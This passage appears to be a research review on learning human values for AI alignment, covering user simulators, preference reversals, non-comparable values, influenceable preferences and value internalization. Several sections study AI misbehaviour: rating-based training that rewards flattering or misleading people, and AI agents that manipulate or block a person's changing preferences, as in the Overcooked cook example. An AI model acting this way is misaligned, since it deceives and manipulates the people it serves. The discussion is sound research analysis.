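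The most promising recent simulator is *MIMESIS* (2026), which was trained on human conversations and then trained to show 13 realistic habits at suitable moments. In tests with nine other simulated users across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5. This suggests that they hadn't simply learned to exploit one simulator. But all nine test users were models, and the Hanabi agents that played well with separately trained partners still did badly with people.

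Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could use simulated users for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same agent still performs best. Developers could also tune a simulator on one set of human conversations and test it against different people and tasks. These steps would still require human data, but far less than replacing every simulated conversation with a real one.

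## Goals that come from social life

Most synthetic agents, including customers simulated by language models, get their goals from a designer before any interaction begins. People often work out what they want only when somebody asks. They also pick up goals from parents and friends, and change their minds after living with a choice. An AI that understood human planning perfectly could therefore still go wrong by looking for a fixed set of goals that a person doesn't have.

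### Preferences that form when someone asks

Suppose a woman can have one of two lottery tickets. The first gives her a 90% chance of $10 and the second a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Given the choice, she takes the first. But when someone asks for the lowest price she would accept for each, she says $8 for the first and $12 for the second.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, a *preference reversal*, in 1971. Many economists were sceptical, because a person with these preferences is easy to exploit. If the woman would also buy at her selling prices, she would swap the second ticket for the first, sell that for $8, and buy back the second for $12, leaving her with the same ticket but $4 poorer. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as weak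 incentives, but they found it in their own experiments too.

Random error doesn't explain this well, because most people who reverse their preference do so in the same direction. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. An observer who saw only the woman's choice would infer that she prefers the first ticket, and one who saw only her prices would infer the opposite, but she may have no underlying preference between the two tickets.

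Asking people for their reasons doesn't always help. In experiments on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. The group later found that people became more likely to choose the face they wrongly believed they had picked. An AI that tells a user what she seems to like could therefore help create that preference.

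These findings concern tickets of equal average value and photographs of strangers. They don't show that people lack settled preferences about their children or their work, and someone who overlooks a switched photograph may just be inattentive. But an AI assistant would face many small choices of this kind. A designer could add preference reversals to a simulated user as planning errors on top of a fixed reward function, but an AI trained with that user would learn to assume that a true ranking always exists, when a real person may not have decided.

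### What a reward function leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences leave out too much to represent human values. A preference only ranks two options. People base that ranking on reasons, which draw on ideas such as honesty, beauty or health, and an AI that learns the ranking without the reasons can't tell how people would rank new options.

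The reward functions in most IRL research score each step by the current state of the world and the action taken, then add up the scores. Suppose a man visits his aunt on Sunday because he promised to. If the state records only where everyone is and what they are doing, it is the same whether or not he promised, so the reward for visiting must be the same too.

A single number also can't represent values that a person is unable to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide her choice, but she may still be unable to choose. Giving each country a single score can't represent this, because if two scores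 are equal, raising either one makes it the larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps.

Other people's values are also part of what a person wants. A parent cares about a child for the child's own sake, whereas someone may follow a social norm only because it is convenient. A person's goals and obligations also differ between roles, such as parent and employee, so a reward function learned from someone's behaviour at work may be a poor guide to what she wants at home.

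Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as cost or honesty. She then weighs these judgements against one another according to the situation, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses an action. A synthetic agent built this way could give honesty more weight with a friend than in a game of poker, or hesitate because two values conflict. The paper doesn't test this framework on people.

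### The case for keeping reward functions

Defenders of reward functions can answer the example of the promise by recording in the state that the man made it, so that the reward for visiting his aunt can depend on it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for any rule that scores complete courses of events. If the state contains the whole history so far, a reward function can give zero at every step until the end and then give the rule's score. An agent that maximises this reward will also maximise the score.

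So a reward function can express promises, loyalty, or the wish for one's life to make sense as a story. But the proof doesn't show how to learn such a function. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences of actions, and each could have its own score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that unrestricted scores also bring back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges might like apples better, or might value only that exact sequence of purchases.

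In practice, a designer would add only a few facts about the past and would have to know which ones matter, but the result may still be a good approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single number is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any richer description of preferences will be harder to learn and use.

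This defence covers most of the tasks that researchers have used to test value inference, such as building an assigned house in Minecraft. It doesn't cover an assistant that helps someone with her whole life for years. Gaps in preferences also complicate the main advantage of simulation, which is that inferences can be scored against a known answer. If a simulated woman can't compare the two countries, the correct inference is that she has no preference between them, and a training method that always requires a ranking will penalise the AI for that answer.

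### Which version of a person should count

Carroll and colleagues use several imaginary cases to study preferences that an AI can change. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energetic, and she becomes tired again whenever the AI leaves her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired.

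Suppose the AI makes five decisions, starting when Diana is tired. Its best policy depends on which Diana does the scoring.

| Whose ratings count | Total if the AI always nudges | Total if it never nudges | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana as she was at the start | −500 | 50 | Never nudge |
| Diana as she is at each decision | 300 | 50 | Always nudge |
| Diana as she is at the end | 500 | 50 | Always nudge |

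Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana, because the energetic Diana seems a better judge of what is good for her. In another case, the AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea at first, but wants to see more once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues gave Bob's case the same mathematical structure as Diana's, including the ratings. If Diana's later judgement should count and Bob's shouldn't, no row of the table is right for both.

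One could object that the numbers leave out what makes the cases different, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help, but doubt that designers could identify and collect everything relevant. Even Diana's case is open to dispute, since she might reasonably want the trainer to respect her wish to be left alone.

Existing training methods implicitly correspond to rows of the table. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the third, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Such training can therefore reward a model for flattering or misleading them.

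Aiyen's rule of scoring the predictor by the user's original goal corresponds to the first row. Such a rule can give an AI a reason to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Overcooked in which a cook comes to enjoy whatever she does. Her extra reward is

θ for each onion she delivers, and 1 − θ for each plate

Each onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it. A cook who starts at θ = 0 cares only about plates, but after three onions θ is 0.875 and she mostly enjoys onions. A robot that served only her original taste would have a reason to keep her from picking up any onions. A robot that served her taste at each moment might block the plates until she learned to like onions, because every soup needs three onions but only one plate.

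Programmers could easily build simulated users whose tastes change like this, and an AI could learn from them that people's goals can change and how its own actions change them. But designers would still have to decide which changes the AI should respect. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found that each either encouraged influence that people might object to or was too cautious. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing. That rule protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

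### Whether people learn to want status

Cannell expects human-like goals to develop in simulated societies without anyone programming them in. Whether this is plausible depends on which human drives are inborn, a question on which he and Byrnes disagree in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. They disagree most clearly about the desire for status.

Byrnes believes that the desire for status is innate. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits that reward specific things, and people seek status partly because some of these circuits reward it. He accepts that status tends to give people more power over their future, which may be why the drive evolved. But a baby can't work out which actions will increase its power, and even adults often gain power without understanding how. Someone with a quick temper, for instance, may get a reputation that discourages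 others from crossing him, even if he has never thought about the benefits of being feared.

Cannell thinks that children learn to seek status very early from a more general drive to control whatever affects them. A baby learns to move its arms because its brain rewards control. Its parents' beliefs and moods also have a huge effect on its life, so it tries to influence those too. Cannell argues that a general learning signal rewards the child in the same way for controlling the position of an arm or the opinion of a parent, so the child comes to want to be well thought of.

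Byrnes and Cannell agree more about other social drives. Both think that inborn circuits can be crude and still guide learning. Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem has an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A simple detector like this could help the rest of the brain attach an inborn drive to the concept of a person, which it learns later. Cannell accepts that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts, and expects reproducing them in AI to be a big research project. Byrnes thinks there may be about 30 such instincts, and suspects that Cannell expects closer to five.

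In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell claims that highly intelligent systems all end up with much the same primary objectives and differ mainly because of their data. His concession about altruism weakens this claim. If altruism needs particular instincts, the designers will have to get those right as well as the culture.

Byrnes also gives a reason why a mistake could go unnoticed. He expects that brain-like systems with a thousand different reward functions could develop a thousand very different sets of desires, yet all behave alike for a while, because allies and resources are useful for almost any purpose. The inhabitants of a simulated village might therefore compete for status as people do, but only as a means to other things. The difference would show when status stopped being useful. A retired athlete may be upset when someone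 breaks her record, even though it does her no practical harm, whereas an agent that had valued its rank only as a means to other things would not care. An AI that had learned about people from such agents might see no reason to avoid upsetting the athlete.

Neither Byrnes nor Cannell offers an experiment that would settle whether status-seeking is innate or learned. Researchers could give simulated agents only curiosity and a drive for control, and see whether they came to seek status. If they did, it would show that status-seeking can be learned, though not that people learn it that way. If the agents kept seeking status after it stopped bringing rewards, that wouldn't prove the drive was innate, because a learned goal can outlast the rewards that taught it.

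### Learning values from approval

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated how this might happen. A learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square, so it comes out ahead if the walk takes eight steps or fewer. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and an ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, since it now loses points by walking and gets none for arriving.

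Children don't usually abandon everything they have learned when their parents leave the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that they build an internal model of what their parents would approve of, and reward themselves accordingly. Their second learner has a neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward. Its total reward is

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

where R_e is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of walking), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. This learner kept going to the green square after she left, as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

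The internal reward also helped learners adapt. Learners that had practised with one obstacle moved to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Those that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than those that stopped learning (p < 0.05), and not significantly worse than learners that still had a caregiver (p = 0.32). In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that player's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the learner internalised this helpful behaviour too.

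All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the simulated caregiver is much simpler than a parent, since it never contradicts itself and expresses approval as a number. The model also doesn't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell. The formula adds the caregiver's approval directly to the learner's reward, so the desire for approval is built in, and only what the learner comes to value depends on its upbringing. Byrnes could regard that desire as one of the innate drives he proposes, while Cannell could reply that a child learns to want approval because it gives the child some control over its parents.

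A designer could use this method to create simulated users who acquired their values from someone else. Users with different caregivers would have different values, as people from different cultures do. The AI could also observe the same user with and without the caregiver present, and learn to distinguish a value the user has adopted from obedience that stops when the caregiver leaves. The cultural study of Overcooked players couldn't make this distinction from a single round.

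However, these users would also make it harder to say what the correct inference is. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the internal network only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner learned to earn internal rewards by walking in loops, and reached the green square less often. An AI that correctly inferred this internal reward would help the learner walk in loops, even though its caregiver wanted it to reach the square. People can also misunderstand what their parents taught them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a society may successfully teach people norms that are bad for them. In either case, knowing what someone has internalised isn't enough to know how to help her.

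### Inferring values from other values

Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Hardly anyone has had the chance to demonstrate this preference, but we can confidently attribute it to a stranger because a scorpion threatens things the stranger almost certainly values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same kind of inference, and that human values are therefore less complicated than many alignment researchers assume.

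The proposal separates the value of an outcome in itself from the value it gets by making other outcomes more or less likely:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and the sum runs over all outcomes x that the person thinks o affects. Impact is the expected value of what happens to x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't.

Suppose Miriam, from de Font-Reaulx's example, values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 20% without a vaccine and 5% with one. The impact of the vaccine is then (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.2) = 1.5. If she values the injection itself at −0.5, getting vaccinated is worth 1 overall, so she goes to the clinic.

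An AI that uses ordinary IRL might conclude from her visit that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would expect her to return the following year even if she had learned that the vaccine didn't work against the new strain. Under the formula, the impact would fall to zero, leaving only her dislike of the injection, so she would stay at home. An AI that knew how much she dreads the flu could also guess that she would welcome an effective new treatment, even if she had never heard of it.

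A synthetic agent built on this formula would have reasons for what it wants, and its designers would know those reasons. The designers could train an AI to infer why the agent went to the clinic, then change one of the agent's beliefs and check whether the AI predicted the new choice. This would be a stricter test than predicting another visit to the clinic. But De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, not an experiment.

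The formula doesn't explain where the basic values come from, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner address. The two proposals could be combined, so that a caregiver's approval supplies some of the basic values and the agent's beliefs determine what follows from them. But adding up every impact on a single scale assumes that all of a person's values are comparable, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. Such an agent would always have an answer to the choice between the two countries, unless its designers left some outcomes unranked.

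Inferring a person's reason from their action also remains uncertain. Miriam may have gone to the clinic because she fears the flu, because her mother would worry if she didn't, or because everyone at her office was going. Each reason leads to a different prediction about whether she will go again the following year, when she may have moved away from her mother or changed jobs. An AI that had practised only with agents who visit clinics for their health would probably not consider the other two reasons.
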